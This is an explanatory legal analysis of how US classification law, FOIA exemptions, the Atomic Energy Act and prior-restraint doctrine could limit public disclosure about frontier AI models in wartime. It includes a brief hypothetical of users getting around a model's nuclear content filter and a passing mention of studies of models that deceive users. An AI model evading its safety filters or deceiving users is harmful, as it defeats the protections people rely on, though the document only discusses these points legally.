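# How wartime secrecy law could end public transparency for frontier AI

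## What frontier AI developers disclose and how US secrecy law works

Frontier developers are companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Most of what outsiders know about the dangers of these models comes from the developers or from testers they give access to. State law and industry practice now push developers to publish this information. In a war, the US government could push them to withhold it, arguing that enemies could read it too.

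Several people would then have to decide whether the government was acting within the law. A legislator would have to vote on a secrecy bill, or on the budget of an agency that had stopped answering questions. A state regulator would have to decide whether to keep demanding reports, and a developer's lawyer would have to decide whether the client may publish one, when either publishing or withholding it could bring a penalty. A reporter would want to know whether the law supports an official's claim that something is classified. If they accept secrecy that the law does not support, the public may not learn that a widely used model has failed dangerously or can help someone attack a hospital, but if they insist on disclosure that the law forbids, they may reveal the details of the attack.

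### What the public learns now

The main public document is the safety framework, in which a developer sets out the severe harms it watches for, how it tests for them and what it will do if it finds them. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of nine laws, bills and voluntary codes up to June 2026 by the Washington think tank CSIS, found that all nine call for a published framework, though often a redacted one. Developers also usually publish a report on each major new model, with the results of their own tests. State laws require developers to report serious failures to officials, within 72 hours in New York, but the public learns of these failures only if someone passes the reports on. California requires a developer only to disclose whether it used an independent evaluator, while Illinois requires independent evaluation. CAISI, the Commerce Department unit that tests frontier models,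 has agreements with Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to examine models before release.

Frontier AI developers disclose some information to the public and some only to officials. Secrecy law treats these two kinds of disclosure very differently, and much of the confusion about wartime secrecy comes from failing to distinguish them.

### Classification by presidential order

Officials classify information under *Executive Order 13526* (2009), which President Obama signed and his successors have kept. Congress has mostly stayed out of classification. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *It's Past Time to Fix Overclassification. Here's Where to Start* (2026) notes that the system rests almost entirely on executive orders, with the notable exception of nuclear weapons information.

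Very few people can make the initial decision to classify information. They are the President, the Vice President, agency heads and others whom the President designates, and officials with a written delegation. They choose among three levels according to the harm they expect from a leak: Confidential for damage to national security, Secret for serious damage, and Top Secret for exceptionally grave damage. They must be able to identify or describe that damage, and the information must pertain to one of eight subjects. Information about AI would easily qualify, since the list includes "scientific, technological, or economic matters relating to the national security" and the vulnerabilities or capabilities of systems.

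The remaining condition is the difficult one for a government that wants to classify AI research. The government must own or control the information, produce it, or have someone produce it for the government.

Suppose a developer tests its new model with its own money, on its own computers and for its own purposes, and discovers that the model can write working attacks on hospital networks. No official can classify that finding, however alarming it is, because it doesn't belong to the government. Officials could classify the result if CAISI had run the test, because it would be government information from the start, or if the developer had run it under a Defense Department contract, because it would have been produced for the government. If the developer did the work alone but sent CAISI a copy, the agency would control that copy and could probably classify it, but nothing in the order would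 then bar the company from disclosing the report it wrote independently.

Two of these boundaries could move. One is the word "for". *Trump memo pushes national security agencies to move faster on AI* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports on a June directive that calls for deeper partnerships between the agencies and AI companies. Each partnership can bring more of a company's work inside the condition. The other is "control". The order's 1995 predecessor defined control as the authority of the agency that originates information to regulate access to it, which fits badly with information that originated in a company. The 2009 order dropped the definition. An administration that wanted to apply the order to private research would probably start by using that gap to argue that whoever regulates access to a model controls what people know about it. That argument seems weak because it would let the government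 acquire control of nearly any information simply by regulating it.

The order's penalties follow the same boundary, applying to federal officers and employees and to the government's contractors, licensees, certificate holders and grantees. They range from a reprimand to dismissal and loss of access to classified information. Prison terms for leaks come from statutes, chiefly the Espionage Act of 1917. Most leading frontier developers do work with the government, so this boundary protects them less than it might seem to. A contractor's independent research is still its own, but a company with cleared staff and defense revenue has reason to be cautious about where that research ends and government work begins.

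The order also bars officials from classifying information to conceal lawbreaking, avoid embarrassment or restrain competition, and from classifying basic scientific research unless it clearly relates to national security. Most classification markings must expire within 25 years. But the order creates no right that anyone can enforce in court, so an outsider's practical way to contest a marking before a judge is to sue for public records.

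One classification decision can also apply to many later documents. An agency can write a classification guide, which tells staff which facts on a subject are secret. Anyone who applies the guide or draws on a classified source then carries the marking over to new documents, without needing the authority to make the original decision. In 2017, the last year with a government-wide count, there were 58,501 original decisions and 49 million of these derivative ones, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute. A single guide entry covering the results of cyberattack tests on frontier models, for example, would be enough to make that whole class of government findings secret.

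### Withholding under the Freedom of Information Act

The Freedom of Information Act (FOIA), part of *Title 5—Government Organization and Employees* in the US Code, lets anyone request records from a federal agency, which must answer. It does not give anyone a right to search a company's files, and it does not cover state agencies, which have their own public-records laws. If the agency refuses a request, the requester can sue. The agency must then justify its refusal to a judge, who considers the matter afresh and may read the records in private.

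An agency can refuse under any of nine exemptions. Four of them matter for frontier AI.

Exemption 1 covers classified information. According to the Department of Justice's guide to the Act, an agency must have properly classified the record; being able to classify it is not enough. But the executive order lets an agency classify a document after someone requests it, if the agency head or another senior official directs the decision document by document. Judges also rarely question an agency's prediction of harm. They accept that such predictions are always partly speculative, and the D.C. Circuit, the appeals court that hears many of these cases, has described its practice as "substantial deference". In 2017 a federal trial court let the FBI withhold the name of a phone-hacking tool's vendor and the price the FBI paid. Perlin (2020), who set out to test the suspicion that courts rubber-stamp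 these claims, describes the exemption as having proven nearly impenetrable. Judges do sometimes order release, but a request for a classified AI evaluation would probably fail.

Exemption 3 of the Freedom of Information Act applies when another federal statute forbids release. That statute must either leave the agency no discretion, or set criteria for withholding or name the types of material to withhold. According to the Department of Justice guide, a statute that Congress passed after October 28, 2009 counts only if it cites Exemption 3. One court rejected a 2014 information-security law because it lacked this citation. The Congressional Research Service's *The Freedom of Information Act and Nondisclosure Provisions in Other Federal Laws* explains that Congress often writes nondisclosure provisions so that companies will hand over private information without fearing its release.

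Business secrets fall under Exemption 4, and here the law has moved a long way toward secrecy. For over forty years, an agency that had required a company to submit information usually had to show that release would cause the company substantial competitive harm. Then a newspaper, the *Argus Leader*, asked for the food-stamp revenue of individual shops. The trial judge found the predicted harm speculative and ordered release. In 2019 the Supreme Court threw out the harm test altogether. The Department of Justice's *Exemption 4 after the Supreme Court's Ruling* sets out what replaced it: information is confidential at least where its owner customarily and actually keeps it private and the government received it under an assurance of privacy. The Court left open whether the assurance is essential. (The exemption also protects trade secrets, which some courts confine to the "productive process"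 itself.)

In the hospital example, a developer could give its finding to a federal agency in confidence, and the agency could then withhold it without having to show that disclosure would harm anyone. Under the same guidance, the agency can prevent this by telling companies in advance that it will publish what they send, because the information then loses its confidential character when they send it. Whoever designs a federal reporting form can therefore settle much of the Exemption 4 question before the first report comes in.

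Exemption 5 protects an agency's internal deliberations. According to FOIA Wiki's *Deliberative Process Privilege*, an agency using the most common privilege under this exemption must prove that a document is predecisional and deliberative, meaning that staff wrote it before a decision and as part of reaching one, and the protection lapses after 25 years. A CAISI employee's draft assessment of a model would often qualify, but a developer's own report mostly would not. In 2001 the Supreme Court refused the exemption for papers that Indian tribes had sent the Interior Department in pursuit of their own interests. In 2012 a trial court refused it for documents from a company under investigation. But the Department of Justice guide also records a case in which a contractor selling security scanners to the government counted as an insider because its interests were not adverse to the agency's.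 A developer working closely with the Pentagon might get the same treatment.

### Three effects that readers confuse

A secrecy measure can forbid a developer to disclose information, excuse the developer from a duty to disclose it, or let an agency withhold what the developer told it. These measures affect the public very differently, although news reports tend to call all three "making it secret".

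If the developer has reported the hospital finding to a federal agency, the agency can invoke Exemption 4 and refuse a reporter's request for it. The developer can still publish the finding on its website, and must do so if a state law requires it. Department of Justice guidance from 1979 described an exemption as "merely an option to deny access, not a prohibition against release", so even the agency may be free to publish the finding unless some other law stops it.

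A law can excuse a developer from disclosing information without forbidding it to do so. State laws that let a developer redact its safety framework to protect business secrets are a common example, since the developer may still publish the passages it is allowed to remove. A ban on disclosure is much more severe because it silences even a developer that wants to warn people. A valid federal ban will also generally excuse the developer from state disclosure duties, because a state cannot compel what federal law forbids.

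| Instrument | Forbids the developer to speak? | Excuses it from a duty to speak? | Lets an agency withhold? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classification under Executive Order 13526 | Only about government information, and mainly if it is a contractor, licensee or grantee | Only as far as the ban goes | Yes, Exemption 1 |
| FOIA Exemptions 4 and 5 | No | No | Yes |
| Restricted Data (nuclear information under the Atomic Energy Act) | Yes, even about its own private work | As far as the ban goes | Yes, Exemption 3 |
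| Secrecy order on a patent application | Yes, about the invention | As far as the ban goes | Yes |
| Protected critical infrastructure information (security information given voluntarily under a 2002 law) | No | No | Yes |
| 2026 federal review of frontier models | Only about classified results that officials share with it | No | Yes, for classified results |

Unlike ordinary classified information, Restricted Data is "born classified," as Quist describes it in *Classification Under the Atomic Energy Act*. It is secret from the moment someone creates it, without any decision by an official, even if the government does not own or control it. Private laboratories therefore lack the protection that the ownership-or-control requirement gives them against ordinary classification. The 2026 review is much milder on paper, since the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation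 and Security* makes developers' participation voluntary and disclaims any mandatory licensing.

### What a war or declared emergency changes

Much of the legal text stays the same in wartime. Nothing in Executive Order 13526 makes private research classifiable once a war begins, and FOIA has no clause that suspends it. The First Amendment also stays in force, as does the courts' presumption against prior restraint (government orders that stop speech before publication).

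War would considerably change the facts to which officials and judges apply those rules. Harm to national security is easier to assert during a war, and judges who already defer in peacetime are unlikely to defer less. More of the developers' work would also be for the government, which is how secrecy reached private science in the Second World War. Quist notes that the Manhattan Project's controls covered, for the first time, many employees of private corporations, colleges and universities, who had joined a government project and accepted its rules.

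The President could also rewrite the order, as presidents have done repeatedly since 1951, and drop the condition on ownership and control. That would immediately widen Exemption 1, because Congress tied it to the criteria in whatever order is in force, and agencies could then withhold more of what they hold. But a new order could not by itself stop a company with no contract, clearance or grant from publishing its own research, because executive orders direct the executive branch. To punish such a company for publishing, the government would need a statute that could survive a First Amendment challenge.

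Emergency powers can sometimes keep a secrecy rule in force after its statute expires. The old export-control law, which kept companies' license applications confidential, lapsed from time to time, and presidents continued its rules by executive order under powers that Congress had granted for the purpose. Two federal appeals courts held that the confidentiality clause still counted under Exemption 3 during those lapses. But the D.C. Circuit stressed, in a passage quoted in the Department of Justice guide, that the order had continued "precisely the provision originated and written by Congress". The precedent therefore gives little support to a president who creates a new secrecy rule for AI without Congress.

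Developers might also choose to withhold any report that no law requires them to publish, as American physicists did with sensitive papers on nuclear fission. By June 1940, a year and a half before the United States entered the war, the physicists had set up a committee to review fission papers before journals printed them, and it sent the sensitive ones only to a limited number of researchers. Quist records that the government had not urged them to do this, and that its uranium committee was not interested in imposing controls when the physicists raised the subject.

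## When AI outputs and weights count as nuclear Restricted Data

Restricted Data is secret from the moment it is created, even if a private company holds it. The category covers only nuclear subjects, but frontier models contain a great deal of physics knowledge, and two researchers at Princeton argue that some of these models may themselves be Restricted Data. If a court agreed, the government could block a model's release without a new law.

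### What Congress made secret

Congress created the Restricted Data category in the Atomic Energy Act of 1946. The first draft, which Senator Brien McMahon introduced in December 1945, would have left basic nuclear science open and restricted only related technical information. Quist recounts that the two proved hard to separate, and the final Act controlled both. Members of Congress also worried that the Espionage Act was too weak to protect atomic secrets, and news of Soviet spying in early 1946 reinforced that worry.

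Congress replaced the Act in 1954 and added the design of weapons to a definition that had named only their manufacture and use. Restricted Data now means all data concerning any of three subjects, which the Department of Energy's *Restricted Data* lists:

- the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons
- the production of special nuclear material, which means plutonium and enriched uranium
- the use of that material to produce energy

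The definition of Restricted Data covers even what someone works out without having seen a secret. Data leaves the category only when officials declassify it. The U.S. Code's *The Public Health and Welfare* requires them to determine from time to time which data they can publish "without undue risk to the common defense and security", and then to declassify it. If the data relates mainly to the military use of weapons, the Defense Department must agree, and the President settles any dispute. The statute still names the Atomic Energy Commission, but the Department of Energy now holds this authority for the whole government, as its *Nuclear Classification and Declassification* (2018) explains.

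The penalties depend mostly on what the person intended or had reason to believe. The U.S. Code contains four offences that matter for AI:

| Conduct | Who can commit it | State of mind | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Communicating Restricted Data | Anyone | Intent to injure the United States or give a foreign nation an advantage | Life in prison |
| Communicating Restricted Data | Anyone | Reason to believe that someone will use it for either purpose | 10 years and $50,000 |
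| Acquiring Restricted Data | Anyone | Intent to injure the United States or give a foreign nation an advantage | Life in prison |
| Disclosing it to an unauthorized person | Present and former federal employees, service members, contractors, nuclear licensees, and the staff of those contractors and licensees | Knowing disclosure, with at least reason to believe that the data is restricted and the recipient unauthorized | $12,500 |

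The fine in the last row is small, but it matters to AI companies because the U.S. Code applies it to contractors of any federal agency and doesn't require proof of intent to harm. A developer that sells a chatbot to the Agriculture Department is therefore covered, as are its current and former employees.

The government can also act before anyone publishes. If the Energy Department judges that someone is "about to engage" in a violation, the U.S. Code lets the Attorney General ask a court for an injunction forbidding it. For public transparency, this is probably the most important power in the Act.

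### When the information comes from a private company

The Energy Department's own rules are narrower than the statute. They appear in *Determining if Information is RD, FRD, or TFNI* in the eCFR, the government's online rulebook (RD is Restricted Data, and the other two are categories derived from it). Before officials classify new information, they must find that it falls within the definition of Restricted Data and reasonably expect its release to cause undue risk. They weigh how widely known it already is, whether it would help a country or terrorist group build a weapon, and whether publication would benefit the public. If they have significant doubt, they must leave it unclassified.

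As a further safeguard, only the Secretary or Deputy Secretary of Energy can classify privately generated information, and they must do so in writing. The department must then announce the decision in the Federal Register, the government's daily journal, though it need not reveal what the information is. Secrecy News (2001), a newsletter of the Federation of American Scientists, traces this rule to public interest groups that had criticized the whole idea of privately generated Restricted Data.

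The rule is hard to reconcile with the phrase "born secret". If private information becomes Restricted Data only when the Secretary signs, it is not secret from the moment it is created. A prosecutor could reply that a department cannot amend a statute by regulation, and that the signature only confirms that the Act already made the information Restricted Data. No court seems to have settled the point.

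The best-known use of the power concerned a method of enriching uranium with lasers. An Australian company, Silex Systems, began developing the method in 1992, and the American company USEC bought rights to it in 1996. In June 2001, the Department of Energy announced in its *Record of Decision To Classify Certain Elements of the SILEX Process* that the Secretary had classified parts of the process. The notice is a few sentences long and contains no technical detail. The owners did not contest the decision.

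Secrecy News later called this the only such case, then corrected itself after the department's present and former classification directors recalled others, including laser-fusion work by the private company KMS Fusion in the early 1970s. In the correction, Secrecy News also distinguished SILEX, a new invention, from most disputes with individual authors, which have concerned information the government had already generated and classified.

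The same distinction applies to AI. If a model reproduces a weapon secret that officials classified decades ago, the department could probably confirm, without the Secretary's signature, that the output is classified. But a better way to enrich uranium that a model invents is new private information, and under present rules the Secretary or the deputy decides whether to classify it.

### The hydrogen bomb article

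The leading case on the Act arose from an article on how a hydrogen bomb works, written for *The Progressive*, a small political monthly. Howard Morland, a freelance writer with no security clearance, researched the article for about six months by interviewing scientists and Energy Department employees and reading public sources. He and his editors thought secrecy kept citizens from debating nuclear weapons properly. On February 27, 1979, an editor sent the department a copy and asked it to check the technical accuracy.

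Officials replied that a significant portion was Restricted Data, and offered to help rewrite those passages. The magazine declined, and the government sued. The government conceded that some of the information was already public, but its lawyers argued that the danger lay in "concepts never heretofore disclosed in conjunction with one another".

The trial judge agreed. In *United States v. Progressive, Inc*, Warren (1979) thought the article might help a medium-sized country move faster by letting it avoid some unproductive approaches, though he did not consider it a do-it-yourself guide, since a hydrogen bomb takes a large industry and skilled scientists. He also gave weight to Morland's skill, because even where the facts were public, someone had to recognize which ones mattered and guess correctly about the rest.

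Eight years earlier, the Supreme Court had let newspapers publish the Pentagon Papers, a classified history of decisions on Vietnam. Warren considered that case different because the papers were history and no specific statute had forbidden their publication. He invited the two sides to try mediation, and when that did not settle the dispute, he issued a preliminary injunction forbidding publication until the case was decided. He held that the injunction met the First Amendment's demanding test for prior restraints.

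Warren barely explained why he found that the editors had reason to believe the article would injure the United States or help a foreign nation. He did note in his findings of fact that, before the government sued, two senior officials had told them it would.

In June the defendants presented evidence that the secret was already public. Two government weapons reports containing the same concepts had been on the open shelves of a library at Los Alamos because officials had declassified them by mistake. Warren refused to lift the injunction. He ruled that the mistake had not put the reports in the public domain, and that newspaper and magazine articles on the subject were too speculative to count.

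The case ended without a ruling on appeal. In September a newspaper in Madison, Wisconsin, printed a letter in which Chuck Hansen, a programmer who collected information about nuclear weapons as a hobby, explained what he had deduced about the bomb. The government dropped its case as moot, and the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Seventh Circuit, in *United States v. Progressive, Inc* (1979), dismissed the appeal on October 1. *The Progressive* ran the article in November. That left only one trial judge's preliminary view that publication would "likely" break the law, which no other court has to follow. Government lawyers would still cite it because there is little other precedent.

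The lawsuit also did some of the damage the government wanted to prevent. Scientists at Argonne National Laboratory complained to a senator that the government had tacitly confirmed that Morland's design was substantially correct, which nobody could have established from public sources. The eCFR's *Management of Restricted Data (RD), Formerly Restricted Data (FRD)*, which contains the department's current rules, forbids anyone with access to Restricted Data from confirming the accuracy of such information in the open literature. A developer therefore can't count on an official to tell it whether its model's answer is right.

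Three years before the Morland affair, a Princeton undergraduate named John Aristotle Phillips designed an atomic bomb on paper. He needed a good mark in an arms-control seminar that the physicist Freeman Dyson helped to teach, according to Princeton Alumni Weekly's *Rally 'Round the Cannon*. By Time's account, his sources were all public, but his paper became a top-secret document. No court reviewed the decision to classify it, so that decision carries no legal authority. Phillips is a useful comparison for AI because, roughly like a model, he had ordinary training in physics, public documents and the persistence to put them together.

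### A model's answer

In *AI “Born Secret”?*, Princeton researchers Kylie Zhang and Peter Henderson use the *Progressive* ruling as a guide to how courts might apply the Act to AI. A court would have to decide whether the information concerns one of the three subjects and whether officials have released it, and then whether a person has communicated it and with what state of mind.

If a chatbot correctly tells a user how to design a nuclear weapon, and the answer goes beyond anything officials have released, it is very probably Restricted Data. Zhang and Henderson see a high chance of liability even if the model assembled the answer from public sources, and Warren's ruling, though limited, supports them. Most answers on nuclear subjects would not raise this issue, because the department presumes that basic science, civilian power reactors and the general effects of nuclear weapons are unclassified.

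It is harder to say who communicated the answer. A model is not a person in law, so the offender would have to be the developer or a user. The developer runs the service that sends the text, so a court could find that the developer transmitted it. But unlike the editors of *The Progressive*, who had read Morland's article, the developer's staff do not read most answers before they go out.

Zhang and Henderson think the government could prove state of mind without much difficulty. On their reading, Warren assumed the editors had "reason to believe" once the government had shown that the information was dangerous. They think this would be easier to prove against a developer that has publicly warned of nuclear risks, and quote Anthropic's October 2024 statement that it was "substantially closer to such risks" than a year before.

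The statute requires reason to believe that the data "will be utilized" to injure the country or help a foreign one. A developer's general warning that models might one day help people build weapons does not show that it had reason to believe this about a particular answer to a particular user. The editors had received warnings about a specific manuscript. A developer would be in their position if the Energy Department told it that its model was giving out weapon designs and it continued anyway. If courts did treat public warnings as proof of guilt, lawyers would advise developers to stop issuing them, and the public would lose safety information that was never secret.

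A user who merely receives the answer commits no offence unless they intend to injure the United States or help a foreign nation. Safety testers face more legal risk. If they elicit such an answer and paste it into a report, the report contains Restricted Data. If their employer has a federal contract, they could face the $12,500 fine, however good their motives, for knowingly giving that report to someone without clearance, which includes most state regulators.

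### Open weights

Some developers publish their models' weights, the numbers learned in training that make up the working model. Anyone can then copy them, run the model in private and train away its refusals. Zhang and Henderson argue that such weights might be born secret from the moment nuclear information enters them, if the public can extract it. They suggest that this might apply only to the particular weights that hold the information.

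The statute's wording supports their argument in ways they don't mention. The communication offence covers information "involving or incorporating" Restricted Data, so the government would not have to show that a list of numbers is itself data about weapons. The offence also covers a "model", though Congress in 1954 plainly meant a physical one. Communication is also easy to establish. Warren held that printing something in a magazine counts as communication, and uploading a file for anyone to download is hardly different.

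The argument's weak point is the word "incorporating". If a model memorized a secret document that leaked into its training data, its weights would hold the secret much as an encrypted disk would, and Zhang and Henderson's argument would be strong. But a model might instead have learned physics from textbooks and derive the answer when someone asks, in which case nothing secret exists until it does. If weights "incorporate" every answer a model could derive, then so does the mind of every competent physicist, and Phillips's mind contained Restricted Data before he began writing. Frontier models long ago passed the level of a physics undergraduate, so derivation is a realistic possibility, and a tester who sees only the answer can't easily tell whether the model derived it or memorized it.

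Treating only some of a model's weights as secret would be technically difficult, because what a model learns about a subject is spread across many weights, most of which also serve other purposes. Researchers have no reliable way to remove one subject and leave the rest intact. In the *Progressive* case, the government asked only for the deletion of some technical passages, and Warren relied on the fact that the magazine could still make its argument about secrecy without them. An injunction against an open-weight model would block the whole model, including its uses in medicine and programming, which a judge should find much harder to justify. The developer could remove nuclear material from the training data and retrain the model, but that would be expensive and might not work on a model that reasons well from basic physics.

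State of mind is easier to prove for published weights than for a single answer, at least against a developer that has tested its model. Publication makes the weights available to every foreign government. A developer that knows its model gives accurate weapon designs could hardly deny having reason to believe that a foreign government would use it. A developer that never tested its model could deny this more plausibly, so the Act gives developers a perverse reason not to test.

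Zhang and Henderson point out that nobody can take back published weights. Under the department's rules, an unauthorized disclosure does not automatically declassify information, so the law would still treat the copies on thousands of private computers as containing Restricted Data.

### Closed weights behind a filter

Most leading developers keep their weights on their own or rented computers and screen the model's outputs. Zhang and Henderson suggest that if a developer can stop a model from revealing nuclear secrets, only its outputs, not the model itself, might be born secret.

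It is hard to read the Act as making the status of a model's weights depend on an output filter. The filter affects whether anyone communicates Restricted Data, not whether the weights incorporate it. If the weights do incorporate it, engineers who can open the file have access to Restricted Data without the clearance the Act requires, and so do the cloud company's staff. The government would have to clear them all or take the model away from them. That consequence is a good reason for a court to reject the theory that weights incorporate Restricted Data, and for officials to hesitate before testing it.

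In a war, though, officials might not need to test in court whether AI outputs and weights count as Restricted Data. Zhang and Henderson note that the Secretary of Energy could subpoena a developer to evaluate its model's outputs. A letter from the Energy Department warning that a model may contain Restricted Data would probably be enough to make a company's lawyers delay a release or refuse access to outside testers for months. Unlike *The Progressive*, a company with large federal contracts usually isn't ready for a fight over secrecy.

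### An agent doing research

An AI agent carries out long tasks on its own, using software tools such as simulators and search engines. Zhang and Henderson single out agents that could reconstruct nuclear secrets this way, and say it is unclear when the reconstructed information would become classified. Under the statute's wording, it is Restricted Data as soon as it exists. But the communication offence requires disclosure to an "individual or person", so nobody has committed it while the information stays in the company's logs, even if one agent has passed it to another. The legal risk begins when an employee reads the information and sends it on.

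If the agent has found something new, the SILEX decision is the closer precedent. The government classified that project nine years after it began. Agents can now produce research results in hours, but the Secretary and the deputy may not delegate the decision to classify.

A wartime government would probably look for a way to learn of such results sooner, and it could follow a precedent. In 1972, according to Secrecy News, the Atomic Energy Commission issued a public notice instructing "any person" working on isotope separation to notify it after demonstrating a process. The Commission would then tell that person what was classified. A similar notice for AI would be much harder to obey, because a developer may not know which of its customers' many agent runs involved the subject.

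### How the government tests models for nuclear secrets

A developer can't check whether an answer reveals a secret without knowing the secret. The National Nuclear Security Administration, the part of the Energy Department that looks after the nuclear weapons stockpile, knows the secrets and has tested Anthropic's models since 2024. Anthropic wrote in its May 2025 report on Claude Opus 4 that it does not publish the results. The agency gives even Anthropic only high-level metrics and guidance, to protect the underlying information.

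In August 2025 Anthropic announced that it had worked with the agency and the national laboratories to build a classifier that sorts conversations about nuclear subjects into harmless and worrying ones. In preliminary tests it was right 96% of the time. That figure does not separate the dangerous conversations the classifier missed from the harmless ones it flagged, and it does not measure how much the underlying model knows.

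Under this arrangement, the public learns that tests took place but very little about what they found. For nuclear risks, the secrecy that a war might bring to all frontier testing is already normal in peacetime. There is a good reason for this secrecy, since a detailed result could confirm a weapon design, just as the government's affidavits confirmed Morland's. But it puts smaller companies at a disadvantage. Zhang and Henderson observe that backchannel conversations with officials might work for a handful of large developers, and they call for clear thresholds and a process that others can use.

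### What the Act does not reach

Most of what frontier developers publish has nothing to do with the three nuclear subjects. The Atomic Energy Act would not cover a developer's finding that its model can attack hospital networks, tests of whether a model can help with biological or chemical weapons, studies of whether a model deceives its users, or reports that someone has stolen a model's weights.

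Training methods also fall outside the definition of Restricted Data. The department presumes that mathematics, engineering and basic physics are unclassified. A government lawyer might argue that a method "concerns" weapon design because a model trained with it can design weapons, but that reasoning would also make every faster computer and much of applied mathematics secret.

Reports with some nuclear content are harder cases. Suppose users find a way around the nuclear filter on a public model, and the developer takes a week to fix it. Transcripts from that week may contain Restricted Data. The developer can probably still publish how long the filter was down, how many people got through and what it did in response, because those facts are not data about weapons. The department's rules, like the executive order on classification, forbid officials to use secrecy to hide lawbreaking or embarrassment.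 They also forbid using it to delay information "bearing solely on" the environment or public health and safety, but the word "solely" makes that protection narrow. If a government tester discovered the failure, officials could use ordinary classification for the parts the Act doesn't cover.

Zhang and Henderson also warn that the Act may displace state laws on nuclear risks from AI, because it contains no savings clause (a provision that keeps other laws in force). However, the U.S. Code provides that the information offences "shall not exclude the applicable provisions of any other laws". Congress may have been thinking of other federal crimes, but the wording isn't limited to them. Even so, the provision would not save a state law that required a developer to publish Restricted Data.

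In a war, the Energy Department could rewrite its own rules, and might drop the requirement for the Secretary's signature or the presumptions that favor basic science. It could not add a fourth subject to the statute. Only Congress could make training methods or incident reports secret from the moment they are created, and the Constitution might not allow that.

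## Whether Congress could make AI research secret from its creation

Congress could try to make certain AI research secret from its creation, even when a private company or a university does it, as it did with nuclear weapons research in 1946. During a declared war, a narrow statute covering details that an enemy could use at once would have a fair chance of surviving a court challenge. A statute covering AI research in general would probably fail, and officials would find it much harder to enforce than nuclear secrecy.

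*Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) analyzes the law in detail. Alex Mark was a research fellow at the Cambridge Boston Alignment Initiative, and Aaron Scher works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that wants governments to halt the development of AI much smarter than humans. They consider research classification a sound policy, which gives their legal doubts about it more weight.

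### Why existing law is not enough

Mark and Scher argue that no federal agency has the power to classify private AI research and that only Congress can grant it. They rely on two Supreme Court decisions. In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the Court rejected a rule that would have shifted electricity generation away from coal, because an agency needs clear authorization from Congress to settle a question of major economic or political importance. In *Loper Bright v. Raimondo* (2024), it told judges to stop deferring to agencies' readings of unclear statutes. Private investment in AI passed $100 billion in 2024, so an agency would struggle to argue that control of AI research lacks major economic importance.

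Without a new statute, the President would probably turn to the Defense Production Act of 1950. It lets the President put defense orders ahead of private ones, allocate scarce materials and demand information from companies. Mark and Scher argue that Congress meant these powers for securing supplies, and that none of them allows the President to stop a publication. That seems right, but they understate the importance of the power to demand information. In a war, the President could probably use it to make developers report their research to an agency, which could then withhold the reports from the public, although the developers could still publish the research themselves.

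Government lawyers would reply that the Court developed the major questions doctrine in disputes over domestic regulation, and that judges read defense statutes more broadly in wartime. They might win that argument and still lose on the First Amendment, because several justices in the Pentagon Papers case counted the lack of a statute against the government.

### The drafter's choices

The statute's drafters must first decide what it covers. The nuclear statute names three subjects that most physicists never work on, but AI research has no such natural boundary. The simplest definition would cover any research that makes general-purpose models more capable. It would leave few gaps but take in much of computer science and some of statistics. A narrower definition could list particular results, such as working attacks on hospital networks, or training methods that greatly reduce the computing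 power a dangerous model needs. The list would be easier for researchers to obey and for judges to uphold, but Congress would have to guess which results will matter. Mark and Scher advise against blanket bans for this kind of statute.

The drafter must also decide who settles doubtful cases. A pure born-secret rule would cover research that officials have never heard of, but researchers could break it without knowing what it covered. The Energy Department reduced this problem for nuclear research by requiring the signature of the Secretary or the deputy. Congress could include a similar step, with a deadline, in an AI statute.

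An agency would need to update its definition of secret AI research often as AI changes. Mark and Scher count up to 90 days for White House review of a proposed rule, usually 30 to 60 days for public comment, and up to another 90 days for review of the final rule. They want Congress to exempt the agency from these steps. The agency would have less need for that exemption in a war, because federal law already excuses rules about military functions from public comment. Without public comment, nobody outside the government would see a new definition before it took effect.

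Restricted Data stays secret until officials release it. That suits weapon designs, which remain dangerous for decades, but AI methods become outdated much faster. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) uses an estimate that the computation needed to train a model of a given ability falls about threefold each year. On the same estimate, even the transformer, the design behind today's language models, contributed only about as much as two years of ordinary progress. A statute on AI secrecy could therefore end secrecy automatically after a year or two unless officials persuaded a judge to extend it.

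Long prison terms, like those in the nuclear statute, would deter most people. But they can be hard to use because, as Mark and Scher note, a public trial can reveal more secrets than the original leak did. To convict someone of publishing a dangerous training method, prosecutors might have to prove that it works, which would confirm this to everyone following the trial. A milder approach is to make secrecy a condition of federal research funding. This raises far fewer constitutional problems because the researcher agrees to the terms, but it has no effect on a company that does not want the money.

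### What the government may stop in advance

American courts are much less willing to uphold an order that stops speech before publication than a penalty imposed afterwards. In the leading early case, *Near v. Minnesota* (1931), the Supreme Court refused to let a state shut down a newspaper that had attacked local officials. The Court allowed a few exceptions, such as that a government might in wartime prevent publication of "the sailing dates of transports or the number and location of troops".

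Forty years later, in the U.S. Supreme Court's *New York Times Co. v. United States* (1971), the government tried to stop newspapers from publishing the Pentagon Papers. The Court's unsigned opinion is three paragraphs long. It says that any prior restraint faces a heavy presumption against it, and that the government had not overcome that presumption. The tests that lawyers now quote come from the separate opinions of individual justices:

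- Justice Stewart, joined by Justice White, could not say that disclosure would "surely result in direct, immediate, and irreparable damage" to the nation or its people.
- Justice Brennan wanted proof that publication must inevitably, directly and immediately cause something like danger to a troopship already at sea.
- Justice White, joined by Justice Stewart, thought the government should lose "at least in the absence of express and appropriately limited congressional authorization".
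- Justices Black and Douglas saw no room for any restraint on the press, though Douglas declined to decide what Congress might do under its power to declare war.

Only two justices signed Stewart's opinion, but Mark and Scher treat its test as the ruling of the whole Court. A later court would therefore be freer than they imply to adopt a looser test, although lower courts have used Stewart's words as the standard.

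Mark and Scher call research classification a "classic" prior restraint, an outright ban rather than a licensing system. The restraint begins only when the government enforces the classification label, as it tried to do in 1971. They conclude that the government would need hard evidence of direct, immediate and irreparable harm, and that no clear precedent allows a restraint based on speculative risks, even the risk of human extinction. They wrote in September 2025 that nobody had yet demonstrated destruction by AI. Models have become far more capable since, so government lawyers would have more evidence to show a judge, but they would still have to connect the harm to a particular publication.

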